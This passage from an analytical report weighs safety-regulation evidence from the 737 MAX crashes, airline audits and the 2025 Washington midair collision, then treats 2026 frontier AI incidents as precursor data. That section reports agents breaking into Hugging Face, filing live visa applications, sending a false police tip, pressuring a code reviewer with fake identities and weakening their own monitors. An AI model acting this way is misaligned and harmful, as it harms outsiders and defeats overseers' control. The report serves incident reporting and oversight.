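The second crash came 14 weeks after the FAA completed its estimate, which implied about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. The estimate was probably much too low, and there was evidence of this before the second crash. The day before the first crash, another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with a third pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators described that flight in their preliminary report in November. One of the two known crews had thus failed to recover. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be only 2%.

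Those crews had not received the FAA's instructions, so the agency could reasonably expect later crews to do better. But it had no test showing that the instructions would reduce failures from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100. It could have tested this by putting airline pilots in simulators.

Boeing's own analysis had produced similar results, according to FlightGlobal. This agreement gave little extra reason to trust the results, since both organisations expected pilots to compensate for the design. The FAA completed another analysis on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, and grounded the MAX the following day.

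### What the inquiries could see

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the broadest technical expertise. Its 28 members and independent chairman worked from about May to September 2019 and spent two weeks examining documents held by Boeing. The FAA's head of aviation safety commissioned the review and limited it to the flight control system, although members later added some recommendations on what happens after certification. The team had no maintenance expert, so it couldn't judge maintenance.

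Investigators found that Boeing had changed MCAS during certification without consistently updating its safety assessments. Boeing also submitted the analysis in fragments, so FAA engineers didn't see the system as a whole. The agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's tests were adequate, partly because it had too few experienced specialists. These findings rest on documents from before the crashes, so hindsight had little effect on them.

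The review also criticised the changed product rule, which lets a manufacturer apply older safety requirements to parts of an aircraft that a change doesn't affect. The FAA had followed the rule, but the rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes worked together. The problem lay in the regime itself, so better compliance would not have solved it.

The House committee's staff could obtain company emails and question officials, and in 18 months they collected about 600,000 pages and conducted two dozen interviews. They showed that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had kept relying on pilots after the first crash. In February 2019 the agency's safety chief and his colleagues called that crash a "one-off" in a briefing to committee leaders.

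The committee's broader conclusions are less well supported. Its Democratic majority staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft prove the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. The crashes do prove that compliance was not enough to ensure safety, but the same system had certified the previous 737, which crashed far less often. The staff also blamed production pressure and the FAA's closeness to Boeing, without checking whether these were worse for the MAX than for aircraft that turned out safe.

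The National Transportation Safety Board gave one warning before the 737 MAX crashes. In 2014, after battery fires on the Boeing 787, it identified inadequate testing, flawed assumptions and weak FAA oversight. This earlier case of the same faults is better evidence of a lasting problem than any number of documents about the MAX alone.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General looked mainly at the FAA's own management. In 2021, the office found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old designs was inadequate. This supports the international review, but the two inquiries relied on many of the same records. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable. In January 2020, it called the certification system effective and endorsed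 delegation. The inquiries disagreed partly because the committee was judging the system's long record as well as the MAX.

Congress also asked the National Academies to examine TARAM. *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made 13 recommendations. Its panel found that the method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews respond and gave analysts no guidance on uncertainty. The FAA had one recognised expert in the method. The panel recommended using methods from nuclear probabilistic risk assessment, including calculations of common-cause failures, and having important results independently reviewed.

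The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, so the reviewers could criticise the method but could not find out how analysts had chosen the key assumption or whether anyone had challenged it.

The agency has since revised its procedure. Under the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), a second specialist must review each quantitative risk assessment before it goes to the board that recommends action. Analysts must also share data on pilots' responses with certification staff, who can then check the assumptions they used to approve the design. But the order does not require analysts to test how much a result changes under different assumptions when uncertainty is high. It says they "should", and it defines only "must" as a requirement, so an analyst could still give the board a single figure of 15.4 without the rest of the table.

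### Comparing the FAA and EASA

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also approved the MAX before the crashes, but it relied largely on the FAA's work, so its approval was not an independent test. Suppose each regulator misses 1 serious flaw in 10. Both would miss the same flaw 1 time in 100 if they worked independently, but might miss it nearly 1 time in 10 if EASA read the same incomplete documents as the FAA.

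Accident rates can't show whether the FAA or EASA is the better regulator either. If Airbus aircraft were safer, the reason could be EASA or Airbus itself, just as EDF's safety record could be due to EDF or the French nuclear regulator.

Regulators decided separately when to ground the MAX and when to let it fly again. China stopped MAX flights first, EASA followed, and the FAA waited until 13 March. The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* notes that China waited until 2023. Caution may explain the Chinese delay, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, so the dates alone are a poor measure of regulatory quality.

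The FAA's directive (2022) on returning the 737 MAX to service requires new flight control software, revised crew procedures, wiring changes, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a test flight for each aircraft. EASA required the same main repairs but went further on how pilots would cope with a false sensor reading. It let them disconnect the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column and can distract a crew when it goes off by mistake. It also temporarily banned some precision landings on autopilot, and Boeing agreed to develop an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

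In December 2022 Congress allowed the last two MAX models to be certified without a more modern alerting system, on condition that they have the additional angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false warnings. Boeing has fitted an enhanced angle-of-attack system to the 737-10. EASA had asked for these improvements earlier, so Congress's decision to require them suggests that EASA had identified a real weakness. The decision does not show how many crashes, if any, the requirements will prevent. There will also be fewer differences between the two regimes to compare in future, because they now require more of the same equipment.

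### The 2020 law and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, gave the FAA more control over the certification work it delegates. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating work that depends on those assumptions. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information.

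The law also created an expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated powers, and the panel concentrated on Boeing. After collecting evidence for most of 2023, it reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and that employees in the delegated unit could still face retaliation for raising concerns.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died, but Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the nearest seats were empty and the passengers still had their seatbelts on. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and failed to refit four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, and found that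 the FAA had failed to make the company correct repeated manufacturing faults.

The expert panel's evidence mostly predated the accident, so its findings were not a product of hindsight. However, the panel described a general reluctance to speak up, which could precede many kinds of failure or none, so a regulator could not have used its report to find the missing bolts.

The door plug accident was also a failure of production, which a type certificate does not cover. A long service record does not show that a design is safe unless the factory keeps building it correctly. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, so FAA staff had approved the one that lost its door plug. The accident shows that ending this delegation did not ensure that anyone checked the bolts, which were hidden behind the cabin wall.

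After the accident, the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It allowed 42 from October 2025, and in May 2026 Boeing completed the review needed to reach 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. A limit gives workers and inspectors more time for each aircraft. But the FAA imposed it together with extra inspections and other demands, so no one can tell from any fall in defects how much the limit itself contributed.

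From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Both groups of aircraft came from the same factories at almost the same time, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate the nuclear studies. The FAA (2026) announced in July that production quality findings had been comparable over eight months. On that basis, it returned the task of issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft to Boeing from 20 July.

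The announcement gives no counts, so the strength of the result is hard to judge. If every MAX had taken part at 42 a month, each group would have had about 170 aircraft. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group had twice the other's rate of findings, the FAA would have needed about 25 findings in the better group, or one for every seven aircraft. That rate is plausible for minor defects but far too high for anything like four missing bolts. Comparable findings could also mean that both sets of inspectors overlook the same hidden faults. The FAA could test this by taking apart a few randomly chosen aircraft from each group.

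The last two MAX models went through certification under the new law. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August. The review took almost a decade, compared with less than five years for the first MAX. FAA staff performed or directly reviewed important work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses. They also required a new engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine. The MAX 8 and 9, which the FAA had certified years earlier, had the same fault.

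The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The anti-ice redesign is better evidence of improvement than the length of the reviews, since it removed a specific hazard before these models entered service. Neither model has carried enough passengers for its accident record to be informative about its safety. If the MAX 10 makes its first million flights without a fatal crash, the upper 95% limit on its crash rate will still be three per million flights, higher than the estimated rate of the MAX when regulators grounded it.

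## Airline audits, near-miss reports and the 2025 Washington collision

Aircraft types are hard to compare because there are so few of them, but airlines make nearly 39 million flights a year under some 190 national regulators. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025 and an average of 48 a year over the past decade. That is enough for researchers to check whether proxies such as audit scores are related to accidents. By the calculation used earlier for core melts, detecting a twofold difference in accident rates between two equal groups takes about 74 accidents in total, or about 18 months of accidents worldwide. Fatal accidents average seven a year, so the same test would take more than ten years of them.

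### The risk per boarding

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measure airline safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. Counting boardings instead of miles or hours makes sense because the main dangers come at take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one. The table gives the worldwide figures from their paper *Airline safety* (2024), as Fortune (2025) and MIT News report them. The last column is calculated from the second.

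| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Barnett and Reig Torra also sort countries into three tiers. The safest includes the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada, China and Japan, and the second includes Brazil, India, South Korea and Turkey. The third is the rest of the world, where passengers face a far greater risk of dying, although that risk also fell by about half in 2018–2022.

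A related measure from IATA (2026), fatality risk per million flights, rose from 0.06 in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Two accidents, an Air India crash and the collision near Washington, accounted for 77% of deaths on board in 2025. The average for 2021–2025 was 0.12, the same as for the whole decade, so the second half of the decade was no safer than the first. With about seven fatal accidents a year, the lack of improvement could easily be due to chance.

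### How ICAO scores a state

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, has audited national regulators since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives the number of questions as 790. The auditors mark an answer satisfactory only if the state can produce evidence for it. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is

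score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 480 of 700 applicable questions scores about 69%, close to the world average at the end of 2024.

Every question counts equally, so an outdated procedure can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect its airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a second score from "priority" questions, those with a large effect on operational safety.

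States averaged 78% on aviation legislation but only 57% on resolving safety problems they had already identified, the lowest of eight categories. Over ten years, scores in the five categories covering laws, organisation, staff and guidance rose by an average of nearly ten points, while the score for surveillance rose by about four and a half and the score for resolving problems by two. A state can therefore raise its overall score considerably while getting barely better at fixing the problems its inspectors find.

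The scores also change a great deal between audits. ICAO compared 89 repeat audits and found that 50 states' scores rose by an average of 21 points, while 39 fell by an average of 15. ICAO takes the net gain of five points as a sign that its audits help. But the typical change, up or down, was about 18 points, so an old score is a poor guide to a state's current oversight, either because the quality of oversight varies widely within a few years or because the score is a noisy measure of it.

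### Audit scores and accident rates

An ICAO document based on audits up to the end of 2010 stated that effective implementation, the audit score, "was shown to correlate with accident rates", according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety group. Such a correlation would make the score useful for predicting accident rates, for example to an airline choosing foreign partners. It would not show that raising the score prevents accidents, because richer states can also afford better airports, newer aircraft and more experienced pilots.

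In an invented example of how this could happen, flights in poor states are four times as dangerous as flights in rich ones, and passing the audit makes no difference to safety in either group.

| States | Flights (millions) | Accidents per million flights | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, passed | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Rich, failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor, passed | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Poor, failed | 7 | 4 | 28 |

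States that passed have 21 accidents in 12 million flights, or 1.75 per million. States that failed have 29 in 8 million, or 3.6 per million. The failing states' rate is about twice as high only because more of them are poor. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing states with similar incomes, and by checking whether each state's accident rate falls after its score rises.

An ICAO chart compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. Actual accidents have fallen well below this projection. ICAO attributes the difference to its audits and other causes, including better technology.

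The projection assumes that, without audits, flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999, although passengers' risk had been falling for decades. If the risk had kept halving every ten years from its 1988–1997 level, it would have reached about one death in 9 million boardings by 2018–2022. The actual risk was about a third lower, at one in 13.7 million. That difference is a fairer estimate of the improvement that the earlier trend doesn't explain, and the audits are only one possible explanation for it.

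### IATA's audit of airlines

IATA keeps a registry of airlines that have passed its Operational Safety Audit. In 2025, airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for all other airlines. These rates are based on 30 and 21 accidents respectively, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the second rate to the first is about 1.5 to 4.5. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

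IATA presents the gap as evidence that standardised safety frameworks work. But its members had an even lower rate, 0.72, against 3.09 for non-members. Every IATA member that can take the audit is on the registry, so the performance of audited airlines outside IATA can be estimated. The table combines three years of accidents and assumes that every member is audited and that each group's share of world flights was the same in all three years as in 2025.

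| Airlines | Accidents, 2023–2025 | Estimated flights (millions) | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 77 | 85 | 0.9 |
| Audited, not members | 11 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Not audited | 59 | 24 | 2.5 |

Audited airlines outside IATA seem to have accidents about as often as unaudited ones. This suggests that IATA members' low accident rate reflects the kind of airline that joins, and that passing the audit adds little. But the evidence is weak. The audited airlines outside IATA had only 11 accidents, nine of them in 2025, and their flight total is the difference between two rounded figures, so it could be anywhere from three to five million. These airlines may also fly in more difficult conditions and might have had even more accidents without the audit.

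A better test would follow airlines before and after their first audit and compare them with airlines that joined the registry later. IATA has the data for this. The test would need to classify each airline by its registry status before an accident, because counting airlines that left the registry afterwards as unregistered would make the audit look more effective than it is.

### Reports without penalties

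Near misses are closer to accidents than audit findings are, but reports of them depend on people admitting mistakes. The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to make such admissions easier. NASA runs it to protect the identities of people who report, and an FAA rule bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all file reports.

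*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident, describes how the system works. NASA's experts first screen each report and send out alerts about critical hazards. They then merge accounts of the same event, remove identifying details, and add the result to a public database.

Airlines also run their own reporting programmes. A committee of management, union and FAA representatives reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the airline cannot use it to discipline anyone. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, alcohol or drugs, or deliberate falsification. Controllers have a similar programme.

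Flight recorders capture events whether or not anyone reports them, and many airlines routinely analyse the recordings for events such as collision warnings. A research contractor, MITRE, combines these recordings with voluntary reports and radar data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The programme had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

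Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also limits who can learn from the reports. Even the NTSB needs the ASIAS board's permission to use ASIAS data in an investigation, and it received only summaries of the voluntary reports for its investigation of the Washington collision.

In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to choose remedies for safety hazards. It began by analysing past accidents and later used ASIAS to look for hazards that had not yet caused one. Its members adopt the remedies voluntarily. The FAA has credited CAST's work, along with new aircraft and regulations, with an 83% fall in American fatality risk from 1998 to 2008. That is faster than the worldwide pace of halving in a decade. But CAST's contribution is hard to isolate, because a few crashes dominate such figures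 and no comparable group of American airlines went without CAST.

### Eighteen reports a year, or none

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

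Investigators then searched the reporting systems for earlier close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The number they found depended heavily on the system.

| Who reports | Period | Close calls | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, voluntarily | 2020–2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers, as a duty | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Controllers, voluntarily | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
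| Anyone in aviation, to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army personnel, voluntarily | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |

Military helicopters made 79% of the flights on the helicopter routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision, but the Army's database contained no near misses there. Army pilots may not have noticed near misses, or may have considered them normal. Anyone who relied on the Army's count would have concluded that the routes were very safe.

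The airport had about 290,000 commercial take-offs and landings a year, so airline pilots filed roughly six reports for every 100,000. Like the raw count, this rate depends on how willing pilots are to report.

Automatic warnings avoid this reporting effect, but counts of them can leave out conflicts at low altitude. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. During a descent, the system withholds these instructions below 900 feet, where it would give too many needless warnings. The helicopter in the Washington collision was at about 300 feet when it hit the jet, according to FlightGlobal. Near Washington, the system gave these instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which put the airport 114th of 257 and made its airspace look safer than average.

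### The 15,214 encounters

Radar also records aircraft at low altitude, and its data do not depend on people reporting honestly. ASIAS analysts searched these records for encounters between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024. The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that time.

| Distance apart | Encounters | Per month | Share of take-offs and landings |
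|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,100 |

The widely reported figures of 15,214 encounters and 85 serious ones are therefore correct. The investigation also includes 85 pilots' reports, shown in the earlier table, which are a different count from the 85 serious encounters. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* gives the serious encounters as 0.004% of take-offs and landings, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.

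The larger figure does not mean that 15,214 flights nearly crashed, because controllers often let a helicopter pilot who could see an aeroplane take responsibility for avoiding it, and the radar data do not record when this happened. The total also depends on the definition of "close". In Price (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the head of the investigation's data group notes that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted.

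The 85 serious encounters were more worrying. None ended in a collision, but by the rule of three, that record could not rule out a collision rate as high as one in 28 encounters. At 2.2 encounters a month, that rate would produce a collision about every 13 months. Other evidence, such as the years before 2021, would have suggested a lower risk, but the 85 encounters did not prove that the arrangement worked.

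The danger was visible from the charts alone. Helicopters on Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the Potomac, had to stay below 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach to runway 33, which the jet was using. The gap was smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the river. About half the helicopter flights on the northern part of the route exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

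### Who held the data

No organisation looked at all the evidence. PSA Airlines took part in ASIAS but could not see ASIAS's radar data on close encounters, and the data it did receive were three to six months old. PSA also did not require pilots to report traffic conflicts at low altitude, where the collision-avoidance system gives no instructions. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and it did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety because the Pentagon had not funded a programme to do so. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off warnings in airliners' cockpits.

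The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which employs the controllers, had access to most of the data. One of its systems, which searches radar records for risky encounters, flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near collision. They did not normally check voluntary reports, although pilots and controllers described several close calls in the same period. Another radar system could have shown how often helicopters flew too high, but the FAA had not used it for that.

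Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told reporters that the data were "in their own systems", according to Australian Aviation's *Washington mid-air collision was ‘100% preventable’, NTSB says*. She is right, but investigators knew with hindsight what to look for. The 85 pilots' reports were among more than 16,000 about the airport, and the controllers' 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so nobody can say whether Washington would have stood out from other busy airports before the accident. A fair test would apply one definition to the radar data from every airport with helicopter traffic and rank Washington among them as of the end of 2024.

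Stronger evidence comes from people who identified the danger before the accident. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark places with a high collision risk on helicopter charts, including the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA refused because its chart rules reserved "hotspots" for ground traffic.

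### Nobody had to respond

There were precursors to the collision, and FAA staff had correctly interpreted some of them, but no rule required anyone to respond. Controllers had to report certain events, and FAA staff had to review the helicopter charts every year, though investigators found no evidence that they did. But the FAA did not have to reconsider the route however many close encounters occurred, and managers did not have to give the working group a reasoned reply. At the NRC, by contrast, a finding worse than green can automatically lead to more inspections, although the NRC's early warnings were far from perfect.

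The FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision. The working group had first proposed a change more than a decade earlier. The difficulty of redrawing the route therefore cannot explain the delay, although helicopter operators did lose a useful corridor.

Telling the right people about a danger can help even without a formal duty. During the investigation, one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners and changed its procedures. This is only one case, and the operator acted after a disaster, but it suggests that some of the danger persisted because the people who could have reduced it did not know about it.

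The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* makes two recommendations on these failures. The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, and it should promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. Outsiders could then compare airports and ask why a dangerous one had not changed. But neither recommendation sets a level of close encounters at which the FAA must act, so controllers at another tower could still identify a dangerous route and get no response. A third recommendation calls for helicopter routes to be designed with vertical separation from approach paths, which would address a gap of 75 feet without waiting for a count of close encounters.

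## Frontier AI incidents as precursor data

Frontier AI developers have not yet had an accident comparable to Fukushima or the Washington collision. In 2026, however, several developers' AI agents (models equipped with software that lets them act, for example by running code or browsing the web) reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents resemble the precursors that the NRC scores. To use them to judge its rules, a government would first need an agreed class of events, a duty to report them, some events that nobody can hide, a measure of exposure and a severity score.

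### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it should have used a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

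OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 such cases between July and October, about half of which affected someone outside the company, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its writer, an executive at a security firm, puts the true number at more than 80, based on his own tally.

The clearest example of a precursor comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a July test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

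Some of the cases may also share a cause. Anthropic mainly blamed faults in its test software and operations. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If several developers use the same testing contractor, one mistake there could produce incidents at all of them, much as a generic defect affects every reactor of one design. AISI's own test shows how this can happen, since a single set-up led to unsanctioned actions by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An analyst who counted those actions as independent evidence about two developers would be overconfident. Rules that apply only to developers might also fail to correct a contractor's mistake.

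### What counts as an incident

The United States has had a usable definition since October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published a voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, but not those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

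The guide also covers near misses, which it defines as events that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The FAA, by contrast, had no standard definition of a close encounter before the Washington collision. But two developers could still disagree about which actions are "significant" and which risks are "reasonably foreseeable", so their counts might not be comparable.

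California's legal definition is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
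- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

Deception is the only item on the list that can count as a precursor, because the others require actual harm. Even the deception in AISI's test would probably not have qualified, because the agent deceived a stranger, not its developer. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold either. A regulator that relied on these reports could have received none about the best-known incident of 2026.

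### Duties to report

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. KPMG (2026) found that both states' laws define catastrophic risk by the same three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, judged that another case of misbehaviour that year did not meet this definition.

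| Jurisdiction | Reportable events | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| US federal government | Control incidents and near misses | None that is binding | Voluntary guide |

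The federal position may change. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. California may also go further. An expert panel recommended wider reporting in November, and the Governor endorsed its proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would still have to pass them.

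A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped in some of the 2026 cases, because California's deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A government that wants earlier warning would need to require better monitoring as well as faster reports.

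If California lowers its threshold, the number of reports will rise even if agents behave as before. The state could separate this reporting effect from a change in safety by asking developers to search their 2026 records for events that meet the new definition. Developers can do this only if they kept those records. GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve.

Legal risk may also make reports less candid. California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week that the panel published its recommendations. Hoefer notes that a frank report about what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early, candid reports, as NASA's confidential system does for pilots. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident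 Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal notices to a government body from the continuous sharing of safety lessons. With separate channels, developers could share lessons more openly while remaining accountable through the formal notices.

### Incidents that came to light late

Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers searched for similar cases and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The surge of disclosures after July therefore does not show that agents suddenly became more dangerous. Anthropic's visa applications date from May and August but became public in October. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sharp rise in the second half of the year, even though some of them occurred in earlier months.

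Even the second chart would depend on how thoroughly each company had searched its records. To compare the companies fairly, someone would have to search the same months of every company's records using the same method.

Events that are always detected would avoid this problem, but frontier AI has no equivalent of an automatic reactor shutdown. Victims sometimes provide an outside check. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. But about half of the disclosed cases did not affect an outsider, and a victim may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or which company was running it. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only when Anthropic told them.

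Developers could create a better measure by sending all traffic from test machines through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations, as the federal guide already recommends. If an outside body ran the gateway or received its logs directly, it could count every blocked attempt to reach an unapproved address, whether or not the developer reported it. Some attempts would be harmless, such as a request for a missing software package, so the count would measure attempted departures from the rules, not danger. It would also miss any traffic that bypassed the gateway. The logs would have to be out of the agents' reach, since agents have weakened their own monitors before.

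### Ten runs out of 122

Most disclosures are hard to turn into rates because they lack a denominator. California law requires the state's report form to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but does not require it to cover how many tests the developer ran.

AISI did publish a denominator. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The share of runs affected is 10/122, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95% interval of

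(0.0820 + 0.0157 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315

or roughly 4.5% to 14%. AISI also gives enough detail to divide the total by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

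The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models AISI tested most. It would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

However, the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones (a figure chosen for illustration), the interval would widen to about 3% to 23%. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would also be less certain than it appears in the table.

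Incident counts also depend on the unit chosen. AISI's results could be reported as 19 actions, 10 runs or a few connected behaviours. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident in one evaluation or as about 700 agents out of 1,200. A regulator comparing developers would have to fix the unit in advance. Otherwise, each developer could choose the one that made it look safest.

### A test that can be repeated

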